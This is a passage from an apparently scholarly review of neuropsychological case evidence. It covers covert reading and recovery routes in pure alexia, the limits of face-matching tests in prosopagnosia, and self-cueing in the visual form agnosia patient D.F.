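As in the invented two-route example, an error count alone would not show what the left occipitotemporal cortex contributes. *Reading without the left ventral occipito-temporal cortex* (Seghier, Neufeld and colleagues, 2012) describes AH, a 49-year-old woman who had lost an area of left occipitotemporal tissue about the size of a golf ball. Nearly four years later, she made six errors reading 160 words aloud, but each additional letter in a word added about 280 milliseconds to her reading time. Her remaining reading ability could reflect either spared function or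 strategy substitution.

### Judging words without time to spell them out

Some patients know something about a word shown too briefly for them to spell out, which researchers call covert reading. In 1980, Landis and colleagues described a patient who could not identify a word shown for 30 milliseconds and sometimes denied seeing one, yet often picked out the matching object from several on display. In 1986, Tim Shallice and Eleanor Saffran reported on ML, who could not identify words of five or six letters even in two seconds. ML could still tell words from nonwords (lexical decision) at better than chance, and could judge whether a word stood for something living. Branch Coslett and Saffran added in 1989 that the word length effect may be absent from such judgments.

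Many other patients perform at chance on these tests. Coslett, Saffran and colleagues argued in 1993 that the difference is due to strategy, and that patients can judge briefly shown words if they follow an instruction not to spell them out. They believe that spelling out a word interferes with taking it in whole. If so, a substitute strategy can hide an ability that survived the damage, and a researcher who tests only reading aloud will overestimate what the patient has lost. But this explanation is hard to refute, because any patient who fails may have been trying to spell out the words despite the instruction.

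McKeeff and Behrmann (2004), in *Pure alexia and covert reading*, tested EL, a 50-year-old woman who had taught children with reading problems before her strokes. She read words aloud without errors but needed 404 milliseconds more for each additional letter. In a lexical decision task, she judged whether strings of three, five or seven letters were words. Each string appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a row of Xs. The nonwords were real words with one or two vowels changed, so EL couldn't spot them by looking for impossible combinations of letters. She got 114 of 150 right (76%), where guessing would give about half. She did better with nonwords than with words, perhaps because she answered "no" when unsure, but she could still tell them apart after allowing for this bias.

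EL did less well when she had to decide whether a word named a food or a part of the body. McKeeff and Behrmann discarded the 36 of 200 trials on which she tried to read the word aloud. She classified 101 of the other 164 words correctly, or 62%. She could have got that score by knowing the answer for a little under a quarter of the words and guessing the rest. This is evidence that she had some access to the words' meanings, but far from full understanding.

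The difficulty of the nonwords strongly affects the results of such experiments. Cohen, Henry and colleagues (2004), in *The pathophysiology of letter-by-letter reading*, tested a 19-year-old student, C.Z., who had to tell words from strings of consonants shown for 200 milliseconds. She made 17 errors in 90 trials, and her response times did not increase with string length. She said the task was easy because she could instantly pick out large clusters of consonants. The researchers then used pairs such as SPHERE and SPHCRQ, in which the first three letters did not show which string was the word. Her error rates rose to 29% and 35% on two lists, still better than chance. C.Z. was evidently taking in some of the later letters without working through the earlier ones, but noticing a cluster of consonants requires much less than recognizing a word.

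### Reading words while naming colors

A patient who tries to identify a word may start spelling it out, so McKeeff and Behrmann also used a task that gives no reason to read. In the Stroop task, people name the color of the ink in which a word is printed. Healthy readers are slower if the word names a different color, such as BLUE in red ink, because they can't help reading it. McKeeff and Behrmann compared EL with QK, a healthy woman of the same age and education. The table shows how much longer each of them took when the word conflicted with the ink than when the ink color appeared in a neutral row of Xs.

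| What was printed | Extra time, QK | Extra time, EL |
|---|---|---|
| Common color words, first experiment | 261 ms | 195 ms |
| Common color words, second experiment | 204 ms | 215 ms |
| Words with the same first letters, such as BLOW for BLUE | 58 ms | 82 ms |
| Color words under visual noise | 101 ms | 35 ms |
| Misspelled color words, such as BLOO | 135 ms | 78 ms |
| Less common color words, such as TAN | 83 ms | 55 ms |

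Common color words slowed EL about as much as they slowed QK. The first experiment used only five words, each with a different first letter, so she might have recognized them from that letter alone. But words that shared only their opening letters with a color name slowed her by 82 milliseconds, which was not statistically significant and was much less than the 215 milliseconds for the real color words. She must therefore have processed more than the beginning of the word, although the first letters may have contributed some of the effect.

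EL showed no significant slowing in any of the last three conditions, nor when the words appeared in a cursive font. McKeeff and Behrmann conclude that her covert reading is rudimentary and fails when the word is hard to see, unusual or misspelled. The results for noise and cursive support this, since the extra time fell to about 35 milliseconds in both. The results for the other two conditions are less convincing. QK's 83 milliseconds for less common words was significant, but EL's 78 milliseconds for misspelled words was not, probably because EL's times varied more, so it is safer to conclude that the effect was weaker than that it was absent.

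Not every patient shows covert reading on the Stroop task. Patterson and Kay tried it in 1982 with a patient, MW, and found no slowing when the word and ink color conflicted, although MW was faster when they agreed. MW needed 12.8 seconds to read a word of three or four letters, and McKeeff and Behrmann suggest that covert reading may not survive such severe damage.

### One damaged route or two

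Coslett and Saffran explain covert reading by a second route. In their view, the undamaged right hemisphere takes in the whole word and reaches its meaning but cannot supply its pronunciation, so the patient knows something about the word without being able to say it. The damaged left hemisphere produces the slow spelling out. McKeeff and Behrmann instead rely on the interactive account, in which a single damaged reading system produces only a weak signal. They think the right hemisphere and what remains of the system in the left hemisphere generate this signal together, and that it is enough to separate foods from body parts but too imprecise for naming. On this view, covert reading is a spared but badly weakened function.

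Their main argument is that an intact right hemisphere should read normally once the letter strategy no longer interferes, but EL's covert reading was not normal. They find the same weakness in other patients. FD, whom Matthew Lambon Ralph and colleagues studied, made better judgments about briefly shown words when they were common, familiar and easy to picture. Another patient, about as slow as EL, read better when letters appeared one after another than together, as if neighboring letters interfered with each other.

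Some experiments suggest a more precise signal. Bowers, Arguin and Bub briefly showed a patient a word in lower case, followed by a word in capitals. The patient named the second word faster if the two matched, but not if they differed by one letter. A vague impression of the word's shape would not be so sensitive to one letter, and a word often looks quite different in lower case and capitals.

Neither kind of result settles where covert reading takes place. McKeeff and Behrmann's argument assumes that an undamaged right hemisphere reads as well as a healthy person does, but a healthy person can use both hemispheres. The right hemisphere alone may always have read poorly, managing only common, clearly printed words. If so, EL's results are about what Coslett and Saffran should expect. McKeeff and Behrmann accept a version of this point for the misspelled color words, since their opponents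 already hold that the right hemisphere has little or no access to sounds.

### Scans of patients who can read again

To treat C.Z.'s tumor, surgeons removed most of her left occipital lobe and the fibers that carry visual signals to the word form area from both halves of the visual field, leaving the area itself intact. Six months later she read 79 nouns without an error, but each extra letter added 1,181 milliseconds to her reading time. A short story that takes healthy readers about 35 seconds took her more than 11 minutes. A patient can therefore lose an ability while the tissue that normally performs the function is intact, and a lesion map would mark the severed fibers as well as the area they supply.

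About five months later C.Z. needed only 431 milliseconds per letter, and Cohen and colleagues recorded her brain activity with functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen. She looked at words, strings of consonants and checkerboards. In the ventral visual cortex, the response to letters was about three times as strong on the right as on the left, and it included the region that mirrors the word form area. Regions of the left frontal and parietal lobes that support verbal working memory, the short-term store for words and sounds, were also active. The researchers propose that C.Z. read in three steps:

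1. The right hemisphere identifies the letters, mainly in the region opposite the word form area.
2. The letters cross one by one to the left hemisphere through the surviving part of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers that joins the two halves of the brain.
3. The left hemisphere holds the letters in working memory and puts the word together.

C.Z.'s behavior fits this sequence. She was blind in the right half of her visual field, so her right hemisphere had to receive the letters first. She identified 34 of 36 words that an examiner spelled aloud, so she could also put words together from their letters. The scan adds less support than it seems to, because letters on a screen will excite the visual cortex that receives them in any patient with this kind of blindness, whether or not that cortex can tell an E from an F.

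AH's scans suggested that she read by a different route, in the left hemisphere. To discourage her from reading letter by letter, Seghier and colleagues showed her short common words in groups of three, each group for 4.32 seconds. She read about 72% of the words correctly and did not spell aloud in the recordings. The researchers then used dynamic causal modeling, which compares mathematical models of how activity in some brain regions drives activity in others and selects the one that best accounts for the scans without needless complexity. In the best of 124 models, signals travelled from the left occipital cortex through two regions of the temporal lobe, including part of the superior temporal sulcus, to the areas that control speech. Adding the damaged occipitotemporal region made the models worse. Connections among right-hemisphere regions were not significant, and activity there seemed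 to come from the left hemisphere.

Seghier and colleagues also scanned 29 healthy readers doing the same task. The ventral occipitotemporal cortex contributed to reading in this group, but the readers who relied on it least had the strongest connections through the superior temporal sulcus. AH may therefore have read through a pathway that some healthy people already use a good deal. This comparison is better evidence than a scan of AH alone because it can explain AH's reading without a newly created pathway.

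The time limit did not rule out serial reading, though. AH took about a second to read a three-letter word, plus 280 milliseconds for each extra letter. The words in the experiment averaged four and a half letters, so at that rate she would have needed about 1.4 seconds per word, and she had 1.44. She could have read the letters silently one by one and still kept up with most of the words, and Seghier and colleagues accept that she may have relied on serial reading more than the healthy readers did. The pathway through the superior temporal sulcus may support quick recognition of short words, or it may carry the results of silent spelling to the speech areas.

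### Why activity does not show which area does the reading

Seghier and colleagues also used the comparison with healthy readers to choose the areas in AH's model, starting with regions that were more active in her than in the healthy group. They left out her left superior parietal lobule because its activity was normal, although other researchers have proposed that this region helps patients read by holding sounds in memory. An area with normal activity can still be essential to the substitute route, and greater activity can simply reflect the difficulty of the task.

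An area that becomes more active as reading recovers may still have no special role in reading. The Paris Brain Institute summarizes a case in which a patient's reading improved gradually and incompletely after a stroke. The patient still read letter by letter, but faster. Activity rose in undamaged visual cortex behind the lesion and in the right hemisphere, but it rose for all kinds of images. Only the communication between these areas and the language areas increased specifically during reading. If the visual areas had taken over word recognition, one would expect at least part of their increase in activity to be specific to words.

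Therapy gives researchers more control because they decide which words the patient practices. *Reading therapy strengthens top–down connectivity in patients with pure alexia* (Woodhead, Penny and colleagues, 2013) reports on nine patients who used a computer program for six weeks and were told to practice at least 20 minutes a day. A written word appeared for half a second while a recording of the same word played. Afterwards the patients judged whether written and spoken words matched. The researchers kept the display short to suppress letter-by-letter reading. Each patient practiced 500 words, and another 500 similar words served for comparison.

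After training, the patients read the practiced words 149 milliseconds (11.5%) faster, with the largest gains on long words. Their speed on unpracticed words, letters and passages of text did not improve significantly. Two to four weeks after the training ended, the gain had disappeared. The training had temporarily improved their reading of particular words but had not restored the general ability to recognize words at a glance.

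Woodhead and colleagues scanned eight of the nine patients with magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that active neurons produce. For practiced words, signals from the left occipital cortex to the nearby ventral cortex were 31% stronger than for unpracticed ones, and signals from the left frontal lobe back to the occipital cortex were 59% stronger. Several connections within the right hemisphere were weaker. This differs from C.Z.'s strong activity on the right, but all of these patients retained some of the left ventral cortex that reading normally uses, and on average they needed only 173 extra milliseconds per letter. Mildly affected patients may improve by using what survives of the usual route, while someone whose usual route has no input has to read without it.

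Woodhead and colleagues scanned the patients only after the therapy, so they compared practiced with unpracticed words rather than the same brain before and after. Different patients practiced different lists, so the words themselves are unlikely to explain the difference, but familiarity might. Healthy people might also show stronger signals for 500 words they had just practiced for six weeks, and the study did not train a healthy group. The result shows which connections change with practice, but not whether those connections made the patients faster.

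### Interrupting the substitute route

A researcher can test whether a brain area matters to a patient's reading by disrupting that area. If the patient reads worse, the area contributes something, but this could be as general as helping the patient see clearly. The result is much more informative if the same disruption has little effect on healthy readers. The patient must then have come to depend on an area that healthy readers, who presumably have a faster route, can do without.

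A second stroke occasionally helps show which brain areas support reading after pure alexia. Bartolomeo, Bachoud Lévi and colleagues (1998), in *Disruption of residual reading capacity in a pure alexic patient*, describe a 74-year-old woman who began to read letter by letter after bleeding in the left occipitotemporal region. Seven months later she had a second bleed in the mirror-image position on the right. Her remaining reading deteriorated dramatically, and she became slower and less accurate with both words and single letters. Damage on the right alone does not usually cause pure alexia, so her decline is good evidence that her reading had come to depend on the right hemisphere.

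Her trouble with single letters after the second bleed fits Cohen's proposal that the right hemisphere identifies letters and the left assembles them. If the right hemisphere had been recognizing whole words while the left dealt with letters, the bleed should have harmed whole-word recognition and largely spared letter naming. Damage to her vision from the second bleed would also explain her trouble with letters. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing how well she could still see shapes other than letters.

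Magnetic stimulation can briefly interrupt a brain area, and researchers can apply the same pulses to the patient's other hemisphere and to healthy readers. Coslett and Monsul used it in their 1994 study "Reading with the right hemisphere". The comparison with healthy readers is essential but not enough to show that the right hemisphere recognizes words. A patient who is blind in the right half of the visual field depends on the right visual cortex to see everything at the center of a page, so pulses there could disturb reading by making the letters harder to see. A better test would also measure how the same pulses affect the patient's ability to recognize objects or match unfamiliar shapes.

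### Switching off the usual route

Researchers can also disrupt the area that healthy readers use. *Intracerebral Electrical Stimulation of the Left Occipito-temporal Cortex Induces Pure Alexia* (Marchive, Angelini and colleagues, 2025) describes SV, a 38-year-old woman with epilepsy. Doctors had implanted electrodes in her left temporal lobe to find the source of her seizures. SV read aloud while a weak current passed between two neighboring electrode contacts, usually for ten seconds. When the current was applied at one site in the left posterior occipitotemporal sulcus, she could read words only slowly, letter by letter. Stimulating nearby sites did not have this effect.

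The same current left SV able to write, read numbers, name pictures and tell spoken words from nonwords. But she had trouble with single letters shown for only 150 milliseconds, so her letter recognition was not entirely normal either. The stimulated site had earlier responded selectively to words. The current abolished that response and disturbed word-related activity elsewhere in the left ventral cortex. The experiment shows that fluent reading depends on this site, but some of the impairment may come from the current's effect on areas farther away.

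Patients first tested months after a stroke have had time to practice reading letter by letter, and their brains may have changed. SV, however, switched to this strategy during a few seconds of stimulation, so it must already have been available to her. Practice can make the strategy more efficient, as it seems to have done for FH and C.Z. SV's epilepsy makes her an imperfect stand-in for a healthy reader, but her scores on a standard set of reading tests were normal apart from some slowness in naming letters.

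Surgery lets researchers compare a patient's reading before and after permanent damage, as Raphaël Gaillard and colleagues did in 2006 with a patient who had surgery on the left occipitotemporal cortex. In most cases of pure alexia, researchers have to assume that the patient once read like the healthy volunteers in the comparison group. That assumption may be wrong, because healthy readers differ in how much they rely on the ventral cortex. Repeated testing after the damage can show whether covert reading was present from the start or developed as the patient practiced. In *The Evolution of Pure Alexia* (1990), Behrmann, Black and Bub tested a woman's oral reading and lexical decision soon after her stroke and on ten later occasions over about 12 months.

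### Which claims about location survive

The best-supported claim is that fluent readers need the left ventral occipitotemporal cortex, and its connections to the visual areas, to recognize a long word about as fast as a short one. Evidence from lesions and electrical stimulation supports this, and the stimulation evidence rules out slow reorganization as the cause of the impairment. The area isn't necessary for reading words correctly, since AH and other patients do so without it, but it may still improve accuracy. AH read 96% of regularly spelled short words correctly when each appeared for three seconds, but only 82% of short words with irregular spellings, such as "debt".

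It is less certain that the function belongs to the word form area alone. C.Z. lost fluent reading although the area survived, and stimulating one site in SV's brain disturbed others. These findings fit both Cohen's view that a specialized area needs its input and output and Price's view that recognition depends on the whole exchange between areas. To choose between these views, researchers would need to know what the area contributes that its neighbors cannot.

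Researchers also dispute whether the lost function is specific to words. AH could name 70 of 76 pictures with unlimited time but scored only 48% when she had to name three in 4.5 seconds. Her lesion may have impaired the rapid recognition of complicated shapes in general, and reading may suffer most because it relies on it most. SV, by contrast, named pictures normally during stimulation that disrupted her reading. However, she named them one at a time, and AH had difficulty only under time pressure.

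Some patients depend on the right hemisphere to identify letters, but that does not mean healthy readers use it to recognize words, or that it acquired a new function after the damage. The hypothesis that some people, healthy or not, read short words by a route through the superior temporal sulcus is reasonable, but Seghier and colleagues inferred it from patterns of activity. The obvious next experiment is to stimulate that region in patients like AH and see whether they can no longer read short words quickly.

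## Normal scores on face-matching tests in prosopagnosia

Prosopagnosia is a severe difficulty in recognizing people by their faces. Acquired prosopagnosia follows damage to the occipitotemporal cortex, often on the right side of the brain, whereas people with developmental prosopagnosia have had the difficulty all their lives without any injury. *The man who mistook his neuropsychologist for a popstar* (Jansari, Miller and colleagues, 2015) describes DY, a sales executive who had a bleed in the back of his right hemisphere in 2001. In the hospital he did not recognize his wife or grandchildren. He later walked past his wife in the street, and he now memorizes her clothes when they go out together. He reports no noticeable difficulty with objects.

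Some people with prosopagnosia can still judge whether two photographs show the same stranger. A patient can do this without perceiving the faces in the usual way, but researchers have sometimes concluded that these people see faces normally and have lost only the connection between a face and what they know about the person.

### What the Benton test asks

Arthur Benton and Van Allen published the best-known face-matching test, the Benton Facial Recognition Test, in 1968. The person sees a photograph of an unfamiliar face above six others. In the first six trials, one of the lower photographs shows the same person as the top one. In the remaining 16 trials, three of them do, but from a different angle or in different lighting. Each correct choice earns a point, for a maximum of 54. The photographs are gray, show little hair, and stay in view until the person has chosen. The original test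 has no time limit. *Facial Recognition*, the page for the test on the website of its publisher, PAR, still describes it as a measure of how well patients with brain damage match unfamiliar faces.

Despite its name, the test does not require anyone to recognize a face from memory. A patient can compare the target with the six photographs below one feature at a time, checking the eyebrows, then the hairline, then the shape of the chin. In the first trials, where the right answer is nearly the same picture as the target, matching a shadow on the cheek might be enough. Wang, Herrington and colleagues warn that, because the test has no time limit, this strategy can inflate the scores of people with prosopagnosia.

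In 2003, Duchaine and Weidenfeld hid the inner features of the faces in the test, and most healthy people still scored normally using the hairline and eyebrows. A normal score therefore doesn't require seeing the eyes, nose and mouth, let alone seeing them as a whole. This makes it weak evidence that a patient perceives faces normally, though the experiment doesn't show that any particular patient relied on hairlines.

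The following year, Duchaine and Nakayama gave the test to 11 people with prosopagnosia, and seven scored in the normal range. All 11 had the developmental form, so their scores are not direct evidence about lesions. People with this form have also had a lifetime to practice other methods, unlike a patient soon after a stroke. Still, the scores show that a person can pass the test despite serious trouble with faces in daily life. A second widely used test, of memory for faces, has a similar weakness. Duchaine and Nakayama (2005) point out that its photographs contain a good deal of information besides the face, and one patient, EP, scored normally by using that information.

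### Accuracy and time

DY scored 41 on the Benton test, just within the normal range. Someone choosing at random would get about 25, one point from the first six trials and 24 from the rest, so DY was clearly matching the faces somehow. He took 12 minutes, and because he tends to think aloud, Jansari and colleagues could hear him laboriously comparing one feature after another.

Rossion and Michel (2018), in *Normative accuracy and response time data for the computerized Benton Facial Recognition*, tested 307 young adults, who got 81% to 83% right, or about 44 of 54, and took three minutes on average. DY scored only about three points lower but took four times as long. The comparison is rough because DY was around 60 and the young adults took a computerized version, which asks people to answer quickly as well as accurately.

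Delvenne, Seron and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for perceptual deficits in associative visual (prosop)agnosia*, found a similar discrepancy in NS, a man with damage to the occipitotemporal cortex on both sides. He had great difficulty recognizing objects and faces, yet he copied drawings normally and passed the standard matching tests. The researchers then gave him computer tasks with more carefully controlled pictures and measured his response times as well as his errors. On these tasks, his perception of both objects and faces was abnormal.

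The most thoroughly studied patient is PS, a kindergarten teacher who was in a collision with a bus in 1992. Her main lesions are in the left fusiform gyrus and the right inferior occipital cortex, and she recognizes objects normally. In *Accurate but inefficient*, Fysh and Ramon (2022) gave her four tests in which she decided whether two photographs showed the same person. Her accuracy was in the normal range on all of them. To combine speed and accuracy, they then divided each person's average time for correct answers by the proportion correct, so a higher score means less efficient matching. Someone who takes 4 seconds and gets 80% right has a score of 5 seconds, and so does someone who takes 4.5 seconds and gets 90% right.

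| Test | Photographs in each pair | Healthy people slower than PS | PS's combined score against healthy people of her age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Face Matching Test | A studio portrait and a student ID photo taken at least three months earlier | None of 65 | Worse (p = 0.005) |
| Person Identification Challenge Test | Taken on different days, from farther away | None of 181 | Not reliably worse (p = 0.020) |
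| Expertise in Facial Comparison Test | Taken on different days | 2 of 181 | Not reliably worse (p = 0.129) |
| Glasgow Face Matching Test | Taken on the same day | 3 of 65 | Not reliably worse (p = 0.166) |

Fysh and Ramon conclude that three of the four tests cannot detect PS's impairment even when they take speed into account. This is partly because the comparison groups of about her age had only five or six people. Her result on the Person Identification Challenge Test missed significance only because Fysh and Ramon corrected for four comparisons. PS did worse than the larger groups of younger people on every test, but some of that difference is due to age. The safest conclusion is that she was noticeably slow, but that this was hard to establish statistically with so few people of her age to compare her with.

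A harder test does not necessarily reveal the problem better. On one very difficult test, which asks people to match young faces to photographs taken 25 years later, PS got 2 of 10 right, within the normal range because healthy people average only 3.7. In another task, she was asked to sort 40 photographs of two people into one pile per person. Before being told how many people there were, she did about as well as healthy volunteers. When Fysh and Ramon told everyone there were only two, the volunteers improved, but PS kept mixing the two people together.

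### The inversion and composite effects

Response times show that a patient is having trouble, but not which method the patient is using. Two other tests address this by changing a face in ways that should affect someone who sees it as a whole much more than someone who checks its features.

Most people find it much harder to recognize a face when it is upside down, a result called the inversion effect. Every feature is still visible, but people can no longer use holistic processing, which means perceiving the features together as an individual face. Inversion usually impairs recognition of other objects less. A patient who matches faces by comparing eyebrows and then chins should find upside-down faces about as easy as upright ones.

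Busigny and Rossion (2010), in *Acquired prosopagnosia abolishes the face inversion effect*, asked PS to tell unfamiliar faces apart in four experiments and found no inversion effect in either accuracy or speed. A fifth experiment, with the faces of people she knew, gave the same result. Cars were slightly harder for her upside down, as they are for healthy people. Jansari and colleagues report that PS also matches strangers' upside-down faces as accurately and quickly as healthy people do. This rules out the possibility that she showed no inversion effect only because she was too poor with upright faces to get any worse.

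In the composite-face task, by contrast, holistic processing makes healthy people perform worse. An experimenter joins the top half of one face to the bottom half of another and asks whether two such faces have the same top half. When the tops are identical but the bottoms differ, healthy people tend to see two different tops, because each top seems to fuse with the bottom below it. Sliding the bottom half to one side largely removes the illusion. A patient who attends to the features separately should not experience it. PS shows no composite effect, and neither does GG, a man with prosopagnosia after damage to the right hemisphere alone. Healthy people also recognize a feature such as a nose better when they see it in a whole face, but PS and GG do not.

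Earlier studies of inversion had produced conflicting results. Some patients showed an apparently normal inversion effect, and a few did better with upside-down faces, including one described by Farah and colleagues in 1995. De Gelder, Bachoud-Lévi and Degos later reported a similar advantage for upside-down stimuli. Busigny and Rossion attribute much of the conflict to patients who also had more basic visual problems or difficulty recognizing objects, and to studies that did not consider errors and speed together. They suggest that loss of the upper visual field may explain why some patients do better with upside-down faces. These explanations are plausible, but Busigny and Rossion proposed them after seeing the conflicting results. The conclusion that inversion effects are absent or clearly reduced in acquired prosopagnosia also depends heavily on a few patients with unusually pure deficits.

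The effects may not all measure the same ability. Leong (2025) reports that people with developmental prosopagnosia were impaired on tests of face inversion and of recognizing parts in whole faces, but had a normal composite effect. Some individuals were abnormal on only one of these measures. A patient with one normal effect may therefore still perceive faces abnormally.

Healthy people can apparently match features too. CK, a patient studied by Morris Moscovitch and colleagues, had great difficulty recognizing objects but could recognize famous faces, even as cartoons or in disguise. He could not recognize upside-down faces, although healthy people could still identify many of them. Moscovitch and colleagues concluded that healthy people use their object recognition system for upside-down faces, and that CK had lost this system. DY shows roughly the reverse pattern. He identifies upside-down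 faces as well and as fast as healthy people but struggles with upright ones. If PS and DY match faces with the system healthy people use for objects, they have substituted a route that already existed, and their performance is compatible with subtractivity.

DY also uses features when he tries to name people. During testing, he identified a photograph of Ashok Jansari, his neuropsychologist, as the singer George Michael. Jansari had a goatee, slightly darker skin and a gold earring. DY has since learned to connect the goatee with Jansari, and says he would not recognize him without it.

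### Caution and general slowness

A patient may be slow for reasons other than impaired face perception. Someone who knows they have trouble with faces may check each answer several times, and brain damage can slow vision in general. Speed and accuracy seem to reflect different abilities in healthy people too. In 2010, Wilhelm and colleagues gave face and object tasks to two groups of 151 and 209 people and found that accuracy with faces reflected an ability specific to faces, while speed mostly reflected general visual speed.

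DeGutis, Li and colleagues, in *Not So Fast! Response Times in the Computerized Benton Face Recognition Test*, tested whether time on the computerized Benton test is useful for diagnosis. The 36 people with developmental prosopagnosia differed from the 62 people without it in accuracy but not in time, and combining the two measures separated the groups no better than accuracy alone. This is strong evidence against diagnosing developmental prosopagnosia from a slow Benton test. It bears less on patients like DY, because participants were told to be quick. People who could match faces well on the original test by taking half a minute for each may make more errors when they have to hurry on the computerized one. Stollhoff, Jost and colleagues (2010), in *The Early Time Course of Compensatory Face Processing in Congenital Prosopagnosia*, found that 16 people with lifelong prosopagnosia could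 reach normal accuracy with faces given training and unlimited time, but took longer.

Researchers can separate a problem with faces from general slowness or caution by giving the same person the same task with other objects. *A neural marker of the human face identity familiarity effect* describes JG, a 20-year-old man with lifelong prosopagnosia and a normal brain scan, who matched upright and upside-down faces and cars. With upright cars he was 97% accurate and took about 2 seconds per trial, where healthy people typically need about 1. With upright faces he took 6 to 7 seconds and performed at chance. JG was therefore slow in general, but that cannot explain most of his difficulty with faces. His results also show that extra time does not always help, since he spent more than 17 minutes on the computerized Benton test and scored 28, barely better than guessing.

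Cars may be an unfair comparison, since most people have far more practice at telling faces apart, and faces resemble one another more closely. Busigny, Graf and colleagues (2010), in *Acquired prosopagnosia as a face-specific disorder*, argue against the idea that these patients simply have trouble telling similar things apart. Susilo (2013) used bodies as a closer comparison, partly to distinguish mechanisms specialized for faces from mechanisms for any kind of object people have extensive experience with. CK recognized faces better than objects, which also makes it hard to argue that faces are just especially difficult objects.

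The inversion and composite effects avoid much of this problem because each is a difference in one person's performance between two versions of the same face task. Caution or slow vision should affect upright and upside-down faces about equally. PS is slow with upright faces but normal with upside-down ones, so her slowness is specific to upright faces, which healthy people process holistically.

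### Which lesions spare face perception

Neurologists have traditionally distinguished two kinds of prosopagnosia. Patients with the apperceptive kind do not perceive faces properly, while patients with the associative kind perceive them well but cannot connect them with stored knowledge. A normal score on a matching test has been a main reason for classifying patients as associative, and so for concluding that their lesions spared the areas that perceive faces. De Renzi and colleagues, for example, took a normal Benton score as evidence that a patient, Anna, had intact face perception, although she did poorly on a range of other face tasks. NS's perception would also have seemed normal if Delvenne and colleagues had given him only the standard tests. They conclude from his case that the evidence for separate visual systems for perceiving faces and for storing knowledge of them is doubtful.

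A researcher who compared lesions with accuracy on the four tests that Fysh and Ramon used would count PS as normal at face matching and could conclude that the left fusiform gyrus and right inferior occipital cortex are unnecessary for telling faces apart. Her response times and missing inversion effect suggest that people can match faces accurately without these areas but need at least one of them to perceive an individual face as a whole. Her case can't show which one, because she has lost both. GG and DY, whose damage is on the right, show that a lesion on that side can be enough to impair this kind of perception, but DY's lesion covers parts of the occipital, parietal and temporal lobes, so it can't localize the function precisely.

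Patients with the same diagnosis may also have lost different abilities. PS is worse than healthy people at recognizing children she taught even when their photographs are upside down, whereas DY does as well as healthy people with upside-down famous faces. Jansari and colleagues think that DY has trouble combining features, and that other patients may also have damaged links between faces and stored knowledge. DY has similar trouble with large letters made of smaller ones, so his deficit isn't confined to faces. PS performs normally on that task. To show that a lesion spared face perception, a researcher would therefore need to find normal accuracy at a normal speed, along with normal inversion and composite effects, but Anna's Benton score shows only that her accuracy was normal.

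## Self-cueing in visual form agnosia and split-brain patients

Dejerine's patient Monsieur C. could name a letter only by tracing its outline with his hand. His eyes guided the hand, and he recognized the letter from the movement. This is self-cueing, in which a person uses their own movements to get information from one part of the brain to another. The route is external, like a language model's written chain of thought. Researchers can film or prevent a movement, so self-cueing should be easier to detect than a change of route inside the brain. Even so, it has caused long disputes about D.F., one of the most influential patients in vision research, and about split-brain patients, whose cerebral hemispheres have been surgically disconnected.

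### What D.F.'s hand could do

In 1988, carbon monoxide from a badly vented water heater nearly killed D.F., then 34, and left her with visual form agnosia, an inability to recognize objects by their shape. According to Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, she could not identify even the simplest geometric figures, though she still saw colors and textures fairly well and could recognize objects by touch. Her main lesions are on both sides of the brain in the lateral occipital cortex, which is important for recognizing objects by sight.

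Researchers often test D.F. with Efron blocks, named after the psychologist Robert Efron. The blocks differ in length and width but have the same surface area, weight, texture and color, so only their proportions distinguish them. D.F. could not tell a square block from a rectangular one, or show how wide a block was by opening her finger and thumb to match. But when she reached out to pick up a block, she opened her finger and thumb further for wider blocks before touching them, an adjustment called grip scaling. Goodale, Milner and colleagues reported these results in 1991.

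She showed a similar contrast with a slot that the experimenters set at different angles. She could not report its angle, yet she could put her hand or a card through it. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* notes that on video her hand began to turn the right way as soon as it left its starting position, so she must have been using vision from the beginning rather than bumping against the edges and correcting herself.

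Goodale and Milner proposed in 1992 that the brain has two visual systems. The ventral stream, which runs from the early visual areas into the lower temporal lobe, supports the perception of objects. The dorsal stream, which runs to the back of the parietal lobe, guides actions such as grasping. On this view, D.F. has lost part of the ventral stream, and her grasping is a spared function of the dorsal stream. Self-cueing can make either her perception or her vision for action look better than it is. She might use her hand to answer questions about shape, or use touch to improve her grasping.

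### Judging a shape by preparing to grasp it

Murphy, Racicot and Goodale reported in 1996 that D.F. was better at choosing between two shapes when she reached for the target, such as a square, than in an ordinary discrimination task. They argued that she corrected her reach after it had begun, using either the felt position of her hand or an internal copy of the commands sent to her muscles. In 1997 Dijkerman and Milner attributed D.F.'s ability to copy without perceiving to motor imagery, or imagining a movement without making it.

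D.F. would appear to have kept some perception of shape despite her lesions if a researcher recorded only her choices. The researcher might then credit the surviving parts of the ventral stream, or underestimate the importance of the lateral occipital cortex.

In *Concurrent visuomotor behaviour improves form discrimination*, Schenk and Milner (2006) tried to find out which cue D.F. was using. She had to say whether a block was a square 6.5 cm wide or a rectangle 7.27 cm wide and 5.81 cm high. Five healthy women of about her age made no errors in any version of the task.

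| What D.F. did while judging the shape | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looked at the block without moving | 49% |
| Named the shape while reaching to grasp the block | 75% |
| Named it just before grasping with the right hand | 78% |
| Named it just before grasping with the left hand | 71% |
| Named it while reaching to point at the block | Not reliably above chance (p = 0.19) |
| Named it while reaching to grasp blocks of equal width | Not reliably above chance (p = 0.33) |

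Schenk and Milner took care to rule out touch. D.F. wore glasses that turned opaque when her hand began to move, so she could not watch it approach the block. In half the trials of the second task, a motor-driven magnet pulled the block out of reach when her hand came within 20 cm, and the researchers analyzed only those trials. She did just as well when she named the shape before moving, when her hand would have felt the same whether the block was wide or narrow.

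They had more difficulty ruling out the copy of the motor command. They argued against it by comparing her answers with her grip. If D.F. had judged each block by how far her hand opened, calling it a rectangle whenever the opening exceeded the best possible cutoff, her right-hand grips in the second task would have given 62% correct answers. She got 75%. The researchers also calculated d′, the distance between the average responses to the two shapes divided by how much the responses vary from trial to trial, which was 0.58 for her grip and 1.34 for her answers. When she named the shape first, her left hand opened by almost the same amount for both blocks, yet she got 71% right. When she picked up the block between both index fingers, the opening differed most between the shapes, but her answers were least accurate.

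Schenk and Milner conclude that D.F. had access to visual information in the dorsal stream. The comparison leaves some room for doubt because muscles do not carry out commands perfectly, so a copy of the command could be more precise than the grip that follows. This might explain the results for the right hand, but it does not easily explain those for the left, where the average grip openings were the same. However, D.F. had a second to look at the block before naming it, and she could have imagined grasping it with her right hand while waiting to use her left. One could test this by giving the right hand an unrelated task, such as tapping, during that second.

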